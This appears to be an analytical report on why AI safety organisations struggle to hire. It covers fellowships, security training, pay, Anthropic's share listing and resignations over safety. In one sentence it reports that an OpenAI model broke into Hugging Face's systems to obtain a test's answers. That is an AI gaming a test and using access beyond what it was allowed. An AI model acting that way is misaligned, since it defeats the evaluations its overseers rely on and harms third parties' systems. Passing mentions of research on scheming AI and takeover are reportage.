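Funding more places wouldn't necessarily get every rejected applicant in. Several fellowships, including some in governance, accept fewer people than they have room for, possibly because too few applicants meet the basic requirements. Rejected applicants also get little help finding more suitable work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, based on letters from about 20 organisations, found that almost all told people to reapply and nearly half recommended BlueDot. That is poor advice for a good operations manager who has already taken BlueDot's course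 and keeps applying to research programmes.

### Training places beside advertised jobs

The labs' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board allow a rough comparison. The table shows yearly averages over three years, and a posting with several tags appears in several rows.

| Skill | Lab postings a year | Training places in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | About 105 | A few small programmes |
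| Software engineering | About 84 | Mostly coding for research |
| Research | About 80 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Policy | About 30 | Several hundred |
| Operations | About 14 | Generator Residency (27), for generalists |

To employ 2,000 research fellows a year, the labs would have to hire 25 people through every research posting. Across all employers, the board carried about 520 research postings a year, and universities hire researchers too. Many fellows are students who return to their degrees, and demand has grown since 2023. Even so, these factors are unlikely to close such a large gap.

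The table also shows that the labs' needs differ from those of the rest of the field. Kairos and Constellation worry about a shortage of programme managers and other generalists, but that shortage is mainly at nonprofits and think tanks, and the labs post few operations jobs on this board. For the labs, the largest gap between training and advertised demand is in security.

### Security training

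The few security programmes are for people who already have a career in the field. AI Security Bootcamp planned a seven-day course in Singapore in April 2026 for 10 to 12 experienced professionals, covering attacks on models, the theft of weights, the isolation of the chips that run models, and data centre security. The organisers say that existing AI security training concentrates on applications, such as tricking a chatbot with a malicious prompt, and leaves out much of what a frontier lab has to defend. The Heron AI Security Fellowship, also for experienced cybersecurity professionals, lasts four months, and its fellows work in small teams towards publishable results.

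A course can be this short because its participants already have years of practice. Training beginners would be far harder. A university can teach cryptography and let students attack a test network, but it can't give them a frontier lab's systems to defend or a well-funded attacker to defend against. Labs have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, so teachers may not know them either.

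Still, the lack of AI security courses is probably not the main reason labs struggle to hire security staff, if they do. Anthropic asks for long engineering experience in its senior security listings, but not for a background in AI safety, and a new employee could learn most of the bootcamp's material in their first months. More courses might persuade security engineers to consider AI labs, but can't quickly increase the number of people with that much experience.

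### Production code, management and government

Production engineering is difficult to teach in a few months because the results of poor design take time to appear. A fellow can write untidy code in June, publish in August and be gone before a colleague has to change it the following spring. University projects have the same problem if each class writes its code from scratch. One MATS alumnus told MATS that they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder and the work less hurried.

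Employers interviewed by MATS suggested giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, where they would submit changes for others to review. This would teach them to find their way around unfamiliar code. It wouldn't reproduce the pressure of a system with millions of users, though contributing to a big open-source project might come closer. Fellows with better coding habits would still be competing with the labs' own engineers for implementation roles.

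Fellowships give management experience to their staff but not to their fellows, who don't manage anyone. MATS gives every fellow a dedicated research manager, so programmes create management jobs as they grow, but they also compete with labs for some of the same managers.

Many newcomers prefer research to other work, as 80,000 Hours observes. Even people who organise university AI safety groups, and so have some experience of running things, mostly aim to become researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they tend to study computer science or something similar, and technical jobs pay better. Training programmes probably reinforce the preference. Kairos and Constellation say that research fellows rarely move into other work, and that fellowships tend to steer people who were open to several careers towards research. The programmes therefore both respond to and shape what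 applicants want, and new management courses could struggle to attract good people.

People have to learn how government works largely by working in it. MATS's interviewees thought that placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks was far more useful than a policy project done in isolation. Some programmes already do this, including Horizon, which places its fellows in Washington. A placement teaches someone how an office works and introduces them to the people in it, but a year or less doesn't give them the experience of a career in government.

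Other programmes recruit people who have already had that career. The think tank IAPS lists Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior official at the US Department of the Army, on its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* page. Before the fellowship, she had helped write the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons and worked on trust and safety for technology companies, a combination close to what Anthropic wants in its weapons policy staff. MATS (2026) likewise invited applications for its autumn programme from policy professionals who know how government works. Such fellowships can teach experienced people about AI much faster than they could provide the experience itself.

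### Degrees and certificates in AI governance

For many governance and misuse-prevention jobs, labs ask for degrees in established subjects such as physics, chemistry, law and political science. A doctorate on AI regulation could satisfy the degree requirement for Anthropic's rule-of-law job. A general master's degree in AI governance would not meet any of these requirements by itself, although it might help a lawyer or a chemist who already met them.

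The best-known professional certificate is the AI Governance Professional (AIGP), from the privacy association IAPP. IAPP describes it as foundational knowledge for "professionals in all industries". Training Camp, a company that sells exam preparation, says in *What is AIGP?* (2026) that candidates need no prior qualifications and answer 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of which are scored. The exam covers the EU's AI Act, a risk-management framework from the American standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

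Somebody who has studied ISO 42001 would have a head start in one of the labs' jobs, because Anthropic's security auditor has to check the company against an AI-management standard. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a candidate can run an external audit or get evidence from busy colleagues. They are even worse at testing whether someone can draft a weapons policy that two analysts will apply in the same way.

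The syllabus also goes out of date quickly. The current version took effect on 2 February 2026, more than seven weeks before New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act.

IAPP's own research suggests that employers care more about experience. In its *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), 23.5% of respondents said that finding qualified AI professionals was part of the difficulty of delivering AI. Many of the newer governance programmes in its case studies had hired managers from related fields such as privacy. These findings cover employers in general. The certificate may be quite suitable for a bank that buys AI tools, but a lab that builds the models needs different expertise.

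### What the placement figures show

One objection is that many fellows get jobs. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites the 80% figure for people who took part before 2025, and warns that shorter or remote programmes may do worse.

"Working in AI safety" can include independent research as well as employment. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Some independent researchers choose to work alone, while others may not have found an employer. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were.

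A later survey, by MATS in 2025, is even harder to use. It drew replies from 123 alumni, and MATS cautions that successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its table of outcomes implies that about 81% of the 106 people analysed were at a frontier lab and 95% at an AI safety organisation. Someone on a lab's safety team could count as both, but the text beside the table gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations. The coding may therefore contain an error, and the table is not a safe basis for estimating how many alumni join labs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists which fellowships send people to which labs as a question that its data could answer but had not yet been used to answer.

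Placement figures also can't show how many people would have found the same job without the programme. MATS selects people who already have strong research records, and some of them would have done well anyway. A fairer test would compare the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 with the 63 whom mentors ranked but waitlisted. If 80% of the first group and 65% of the second were working in AI safety two years later (invented figures), about 19 of the first group's 101 placements could be credited to the programme. Even that might be too many, since mentors presumably gave offers to the people they rated highest.

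Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants in its programmes, checked the results by hand, and found around 80 in full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations. It believes its programmes were the main reason a large fraction of them got these jobs, because many had dealt with no other organisation in the field. That is reasonable evidence, but Kairos is judging its own work, and these people might have found another programme if Kairos's had not existed.

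MATS alumni credit the programme with more than teaching. In the 2025 survey, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. If much of a fellowship's value comes from letting a trusted person observe a newcomer, programmes could offer this to managers or security engineers without teaching them their profession.

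Good placement figures don't rule out a mismatch. A programme can find research jobs for 80% of its graduates while a lab's security team has no applicants. The figures are evidence that MATS trains or selects researchers competently, but they are of little use for judging whether the field as a whole trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles.

### Why labs don't simply train people

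Other industries, such as banking and healthcare, hire people with general qualifications and teach them the rest, rather than expecting a charity to train them. AI labs have the money to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships, but these are also built around research. Anthropic's AI security fellows, for instance, mainly use open models and public tools and aim to produce a public paper. They learn little about Anthropic's production systems, perhaps because giving temporary staff access to them would be a security risk.

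A lab takes less risk when it trains its permanent employees. An engineer who moves from a product team to a safety team already understands the codebase and has colleagues who can judge their work. The lab can fill the vacancy on the product team with an ordinary software engineer, and there are far more of those than people who have built safeguards for a frontier model.

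## The view that other employers win the candidates

An engineer good enough to move from a lab's product team to its safety team could usually get a job elsewhere too. If other employers regularly make better offers, a lab can have plenty of suitable candidates and still fail to fill its vacancies. AI companies do poach from each other, though most known cases involve famous capabilities researchers rather than safety staff.

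### The competing employers

A safety team's closest competitor for candidates is often a capabilities team in the same company. Both want people who can run large experiments, and both can offer the company's salaries and shares, so candidates choose based on the work itself. In late July 2026, Lilian Weng, who had earlier led safety work at OpenAI, left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, because of her health. Two days later she had reportedly joined OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. This is only one case, but very few people have the background to run a lab's safety research, and she chose capabilities work instead.

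Rival labs can roughly match each other on salary, computing power and access to unreleased models, so they also compete on colleagues and momentum. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google lost Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a week in June. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's models no longer topped the rankings and that it was releasing them more slowly than its rivals. People who can command almost any salary may prefer to work for the lab that is ahead.

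A startup can offer a founder's share of the company and control over its direction, but its founding team may not stay together. Thinking Machines, for example, lost four co-founders within a year.

Independent evaluators offer staff the freedom to criticise any of the labs. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what models can do and what risks they pose. METR is funded by donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to models and tokens, the units in which they measure usage. Its researchers can therefore study the newest systems without working for the companies that make them, though they depend on those companies for access.

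Government institutes offer public authority. Staff at the EU AI Office help enforce the AI Act, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models and advises ministers. Someone who would rather influence the rules all labs must follow than the decisions of one lab might reasonably take a large pay cut for such a job.

Banks, law firms and security companies compete for people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety staff. A compliance lawyer at a bank has a recognised job title and a clear route to promotion, and didn't have to discuss catastrophic risk at interview. Banks also increasingly offer AI work, since finance and insurance had the fastest growth in Ladders' count of listings for AI ethics experience.

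The labs win some of these candidates. Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help design Claude's character. He had worked at Open Philanthropy full-time since 2019, but only Anthropic could offer him the new job.

Anthropic also appeals to people who want to give money away. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an employee described how the company matches donations of shares. It adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and matches later staff one for one on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $20 million in shares gave away $10 million, charities would receive $40 million. METR couldn't receive any of it, because it refuses money from frontier AI companies and their staff.

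### Advertised pay

METR's base salaries now overlap with the labs'. METR describes them as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and the ranges in the table mostly support this. The METR figures come from its March 2026 listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and the range for software engineers comes from Fore (2026), *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

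| Employer and job | Advertised yearly pay, without equity | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Agent Safety researcher | $380,000–500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, staff software engineer | $320,000–405,000 | Yes |
| METR, researcher | $250,000–450,000 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | £65,000–145,000 | No |

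METR says it might pay "much higher" than its range for exceptional researchers. The British institute's figures are a year older and include an allowance for technical skills. Even its maximum is below $200,000 at recent exchange rates, less than the minimum for any other job in the table. The EU AI Office hires many of its specialists as contract staff on the EU's fixed pay scales, so it has little room to bargain with a candidate who has an offer from a lab.

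The labs pay much more than base salaries suggest. Anthropic's compensation costs came to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). At that rate, the average employee would receive nearly $1.3 million a year. Shares presumably account for much of this, since few of the company's advertised salaries exceed $500,000. A few enormous awards could also raise the average well above what a typical safety engineer gets.

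METR had 35 staff in August. If each earned $450,000, its salaries would total about $16 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on its staff every day. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than $134 billion in cash and similar securities, so it could afford to keep spending at that rate.

### Meta's offers and what followed

In the summer of 2025, Meta raised the pay that leading researchers thought they could ask for. The company had fallen behind in AI and set up a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, which it tried to staff with people from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this and told employees that only a small number of senior people could expect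 packages on that scale.

Even a huge offer can evidently fail to keep someone. Kabir recounts that one researcher reportedly accepted a package worth more than $1 billion, then left in September 2026 after a year. Companies normally spread such packages over several years, so this person probably gave up most of the money.

Since then, Anthropic seems to have gained more than Meta. 新智元 contrasts the team Meta bought with the one Anthropic assembled much more quietly in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May. Jumper joined in June, followed by two colleagues who had worked with him on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A quarter of the researchers who leave Google DeepMind now go to Anthropic, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026).

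That last figure is a share of leavers, not of all staff. Suppose DeepMind had 1,000 researchers and 40 left in a year, ten of them for Anthropic. Anthropic would have taken a quarter of the leavers but only 1% of the researchers, and DeepMind's retention rate would be 96%, which is high. The figure also covers researchers of every kind, so we can't tell from it whether DeepMind's safety teams lose people faster than its other teams.

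It is unclear how much Meta's offers raised pay for safety work. Safety researchers with strong machine-learning skills could apply for capabilities jobs, so labs have to consider capabilities pay when they set safety salaries. Information security engineers and weapons specialists do not have that option at Meta's new laboratory and probably gained much less from the bidding. The best-documented increase in pay for safety research is at METR, which has no shares to offer and has to compete almost entirely on salary.

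### METR's unfilled jobs

An old research scientist listing from METR offered $158,000 to $365,000. It is undated, but probably from late 2023 or 2024, because METR describes a promise OpenAI made in October 2023 as recent. By March 2026 the research range was $250,000 to $450,000, up 58% at the bottom and 23% at the top. In August, METR was offering up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. If the $503,000 was also for a research job, the top of the range had risen 38% since the old listing.

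METR still couldn't hire as many people as it wanted. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded the organisation, told Business Insider that she would like to make the team many times larger. She said METR had raised the money it needed, but the supply of people limited its growth. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally.

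Meanwhile, METR has more to do. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help investigate.

METR's standards explain part of its difficulty. Its March listing describes researchers who notice subtle flaws in a method, work fast, write great papers and stay calm on tasks nobody has done before. Applicants usually take work tests, then do an in-person trial of about two days. METR also has a smaller version of the supervision bottleneck. For the group that studies whether models would actually choose to cause harm, it was looking for a leader first and planned to hire other researchers "down the line".

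The explanation from METR's president, Chris Painter, has more to do with what METR offers. METR pays about as much as the companies but has no shares to offer, and Painter thought more lab employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation. If he is right, the people METR needs exist and know about it, but many of them prefer their present jobs. This is compatible with Barnes's claim that people are the constraint, but the shortage is of people who are both good enough and willing to join on METR's terms.

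Raising salaries to fill vacancies is difficult even for an employer with money, because existing staff will expect the same rise. To take invented figures, suppose an organisation pays 35 people $400,000 each and must offer $800,000 to attract five more. If it then pays everyone $800,000, its salary bill rises from $14 million to $32 million, and each additional person costs $3.6 million a year. A donor might well decide to fund something else. METR can therefore truthfully say that money isn't the problem at its current salaries, even if much more money would solve it.

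Other organisations that check the labs' work also expect to struggle to hire. State and federal politicians have proposed or passed laws that require outside audits of AI companies. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to carry out the strictest of these audits. A Massachusetts bill would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. For five developers, that would mean five audits and about 15 evaluations a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

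Irwin reports that two members of Congress are working on a bill that would have the government do some of this checking while the auditors build up their staff. But the government would need to find its own evaluators, probably at lower pay.

### Whether higher pay produces more candidates

When Anthropic hires a safety researcher from Google DeepMind, it fills its own vacancy but leaves one at DeepMind. Competition between labs can fully explain why a particular lab struggles to fill a particular job, but it can explain why all the labs struggle at once only if people are also leaving for employers other than the labs or demand for candidates has outgrown the supply.

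Whether pay enlarges the field depends on where the new staff come from. If an evaluator hired six people from other safety organisations, two from capabilities teams and two from ordinary software companies, the field would gain four people and the other safety organisations would have six vacancies. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones. Some of METR's hires have come from inside the field. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote its risk report in May, previously worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also lost Carlsmith to a lab, and neither move added anyone to AI safety.

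Such moves can still be worthwhile. A researcher may achieve more with a lab's computing power, or may work at an evaluator and find problems that a lab would prefer not to look for. But if labs hire mainly from evaluators, they strengthen their safety teams while weakening the outside checks on their work, and the public loses some of the benefit.

Higher pay should help most in information security, where a good offer could bring in an experienced engineer from another industry within months. That would help Anthropic, which had 47 security vacancies in August, compared with about 60 in AI research and engineering, according to Fore. Higher pay should help least with hiring research managers and people with proven research taste, because they take years to train.

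High pay also attracts people a lab might not want. Fore reports that some applicants to Anthropic pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. Coaching improves how applicants interview, but not necessarily how well they would do the job, so high pay can attract more of the strongest candidates while making them harder to identify.

Higher salaries might also keep people from leaving safety work altogether, which would enlarge the field just as recruiting would. This effect would be hard to see, because counts of hires don't include people who stay in their jobs.

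### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and the shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), the company's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91, plus other equity equivalent to more than 1.1 billion shares. At $83 a share, the average option was worth about $80.

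Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, calculated that the total came to roughly $232 billion, or $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Early hires raise that average a great deal. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, which would leave nearly half the staff with less. These are paper values, and the company's market value had fallen considerably by the end of November.

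Anthropic's filing for the listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also describes a special class of shares that gives employees, other than the co-founders, a vote on certain limited matters but no money. The company also told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", a passage quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). If that continues, Anthropic may need fewer people for some research jobs.

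The listing changes what Anthropic can offer a new recruit. Early employees' options rose to more than 28 times their average price, and someone who receives shares at today's market price can't expect a similar gain. But anyone can now look up what a share is worth. For a candidate who is also considering METR, Anthropic's offer used to be a salary plus a gamble. It is now much closer to a salary plus cash, which makes the money they would give up by choosing METR harder to ignore.

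A fall in the share price would mostly hurt recent recruits. At $20 a share, the average early option would still be worth $17, while an engineer who joined when the price was above $90 would have lost more than three-quarters of their shares' value. A lab that pays largely in shares could then lose new staff to employers that offer less money but pay in cash.

The most discussed prediction is that newly rich employees will leave. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day of the listing. It is plausible, since a person with $20 million doesn't need a job, but it is still a forecast, and a few weeks of trading are too short a time to judge departures from Anthropic. The prominent departures in 2026 related to competition between employers were mostly from other companies, such as Google DeepMind, Thinking Machines and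 Meta.

The rules on selling shares may delay any exodus. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that in August the company had considered longer restrictions than usual. These rules don't force anyone to stay, because people who leave normally keep the shares they have earned. Unearned shares are a stronger reason to stay, but the employees with the largest fortunes may have relatively few left.

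If wealth does cause departures, safety work could suffer disproportionately. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Early employees made the most money, and they are also best able to supervise newcomers and recognise research taste. The company's headcount has since passed 5,000, so losing a few dozen of them would barely affect its overall retention rate but could seriously damage a safety team.

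So far, many Anthropic employees plan to buy and furnish family homes and support relatives, and some are considering donations worth millions, according to *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. They could do these things whether they stay or leave.

Months before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission, 新智元 reported in August. The company has reportedly begun asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted saying they would not be happy. The question is sensible, but applicants who have paid for coaching will know how to answer it.

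The listing could even help METR. A former Anthropic researcher with $10 million could afford to work for an organisation that offers no shares. But somebody who still owned a lot of Anthropic stock would have an obvious conflict of interest when evaluating Claude, and even after the 2026 results, employees will be able to sell at most half of their holdings. Any resulting movement of staff from Anthropic to the evaluators is therefore likely to be slow.

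## The view that suitable people refuse to join or do not stay

Some people have left Anthropic for METR without waiting for the company's shares to begin trading. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, almost three months before trading began, and gave his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks AI companies are on course to expose society to an unprecedented level of risk, and that competition pushes all of them to invest too little in safety. He writes that many safety researchers he knows at these companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their company's place if it stops, but they may take part in enormous harm if it continues.

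A lab that wants mission-aligned staff therefore recruits from the people with the most serious moral objections to working there. Some never apply, and some join and later leave. Others share the same fears but conclude they ought to take the job.

### Reasons for refusing

One objection is that safety staff make a dangerous race look responsible. A critic of 80,000 Hours made this argument in 2023 about the lab jobs on its job board. A company can point to its alignment researchers when politicians consider stricter rules, or when it recruits other idealistic engineers. If the critic is right, even good safety work can do harm, because it reassures people more than bad work would. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because nobody can observe how politicians would have treated a lab with no safety team. Safety staff also produce alarming evidence about AI, which might make politicians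 stricter.

Another objection is that safety staff have too little power. They can find that a model is dangerous, but executives decide whether to release it. Some staff may not know which precautions the company has promised to take. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former OpenAI employee wrote to the publication Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". Labs do sometimes hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it scrapped Astra 6.1 in September 2026. The publication Transformer approved of that decision but argued that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it.

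A safety team's influence can also change after someone joins. In 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The merger might give safety staff more say in how OpenAI builds its models, or it might leave them with a boss under pressure to finish the next one, and a candidate can't easily tell which from outside.

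People who want to warn the public have a further reason to stay away. According to one lab employee, staff can say a fair amount about the dangers of AI, and a provocative post on social media is usually tolerable. Interviews are more restricted, because the company's communications department often insists on the right to edit a podcast, and an employee who causes trouble in the media won't get permission again. These limits matter much more to someone whose main contribution would be to explain the risks to voters than to an engineer who wants to build filters.

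The remaining objection is that safety work may speed up capabilities work. Halberstadt (2026) summarises this argument in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* before defending lab jobs against it. The objection concerns prosaic alignment, which means making models behave well with roughly today's techniques. A company can't sell a model that ignores instructions or attacks its customers' systems, so it needs some alignment work before releasing anything. Better techniques let it release more powerful models sooner. If those techniques then fail on superintelligent AI, the researchers will have brought the danger closer without reducing it. They may also have prevented smaller accidents that could have persuaded governments to pause AI development.

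Defenders of prosaic alignment reply that researchers learn a lot from today's models. They add that even if the techniques work for only another generation or two of models, labs could use those models to speed up alignment research. The objection seems to apply most to implementation roles, because a better safeguard directly removes an obstacle to a launch. It applies less to people who protect model weights from theft or run evaluations that might delay a release.

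### OpenAI in 2024

Several of these complaints became public at OpenAI in 2024. In 2023, the company had set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to make superintelligent systems safe. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but people familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received this. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had come second to products. Sam Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was evidently objecting to OpenAI rather than to all frontier labs.

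In the same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company released former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies in a public letter to let staff criticise them openly over risks.

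One of the signatories was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement. He told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about those risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo could not explain all the departures, but he suspected that many of his colleagues shared his views.

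### Resignations in 2026

Departures over safety have since spread to Anthropic, which had a reputation as the more cautious company. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on its safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026. His letter was about more than AI; he wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). Many commentators, though, assumed that Anthropic had compromised on safety.

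Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

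His interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was more measured than the post. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of seeking money, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

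Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, largely agreed with Coxon in a prominent reply. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. But he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (post quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). He and Coxon therefore seem to have disagreed more about whether someone who sees the danger should stay than about the danger itself.

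David Robinson objected more to OpenAI's habits. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, and announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he wants labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

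Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's policy of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If he is right, a talented editor of system cards can describe each failure accurately but has little chance of preventing the next. Robinson had stayed for three and a half years, which made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees because most of the staff are newer.

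### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he addressed researchers he had taught and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once dismissed colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm. He suspects that lab employees are now making the same mistake.

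He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He accepts that the chief executives are under real pressure from shareholders and competitors. He says they defend themselves by arguing that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and that each company believes only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both claims, arguing that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. The executives don't publicly deny the danger. Altman and Dario Amodei had just given speeches very similar to Bengio's at the UN Security Council.

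Bengio concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is a reason to stay. But he is also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he told lab staff that it still lacks time "and people like you". His call is therefore partly an offer of a different safety job, so the field would lose less than if everyone who left went into another line of work.

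### The case for taking the job

80,000 Hours has defended listing lab jobs. It disagrees that technical safety research at a lab does more harm than good, and thinks that even a job outside safety can be the best next step for some of its readers. It argues that a leading but careful lab could help prevent a catastrophe, that the line between safety and capabilities research is very blurred, and that the main effect of many lab jobs could be to reduce risk. But it tells readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

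The critic replied that many job-hunters would go straight to the vacancy without reading this advice. 80,000 Hours had linked to the advice from its descriptions of the leading labs, but the links had accidentally disappeared for a few weeks, and it restored them. It also removed two of the disputed listings, including one for a prompt engineer at Anthropic. Its position is that some lab jobs are worth taking, so its curators and readers have to judge which ones.

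Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 shows that someone can take the danger very seriously and still join. At Open Philanthropy, he had written about AI that seeks power and AI that schemes against its overseers, as he recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The job's appeal seems fairly clear, since an outsider can only comment on Claude's character after Anthropic has chosen it. His former colleague Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on AI takeover, went to METR instead, so views about the size of the risk evidently don't settle where a person should work.

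The most discussed argument for staying is *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). He coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view he opposes. Supporters of this view think employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whatever their job and however their employer compares with its rivals.

Alexander would prefer a global pause on AI development, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks people should also prepare for it to fail. His backup is Plan C. If the most careful companies are six months ahead of a reckless competitor when superintelligence comes within reach, they could agree to stop advancing and spend those months on alignment, using the very capable models they already have. They would then release a safer system just before the competitor caught up. The plan depends on how long the lead is, whether the companies really stop,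 and how good their alignment teams are. If the best safety researchers leave in 2026, the teams doing that work will be weaker.

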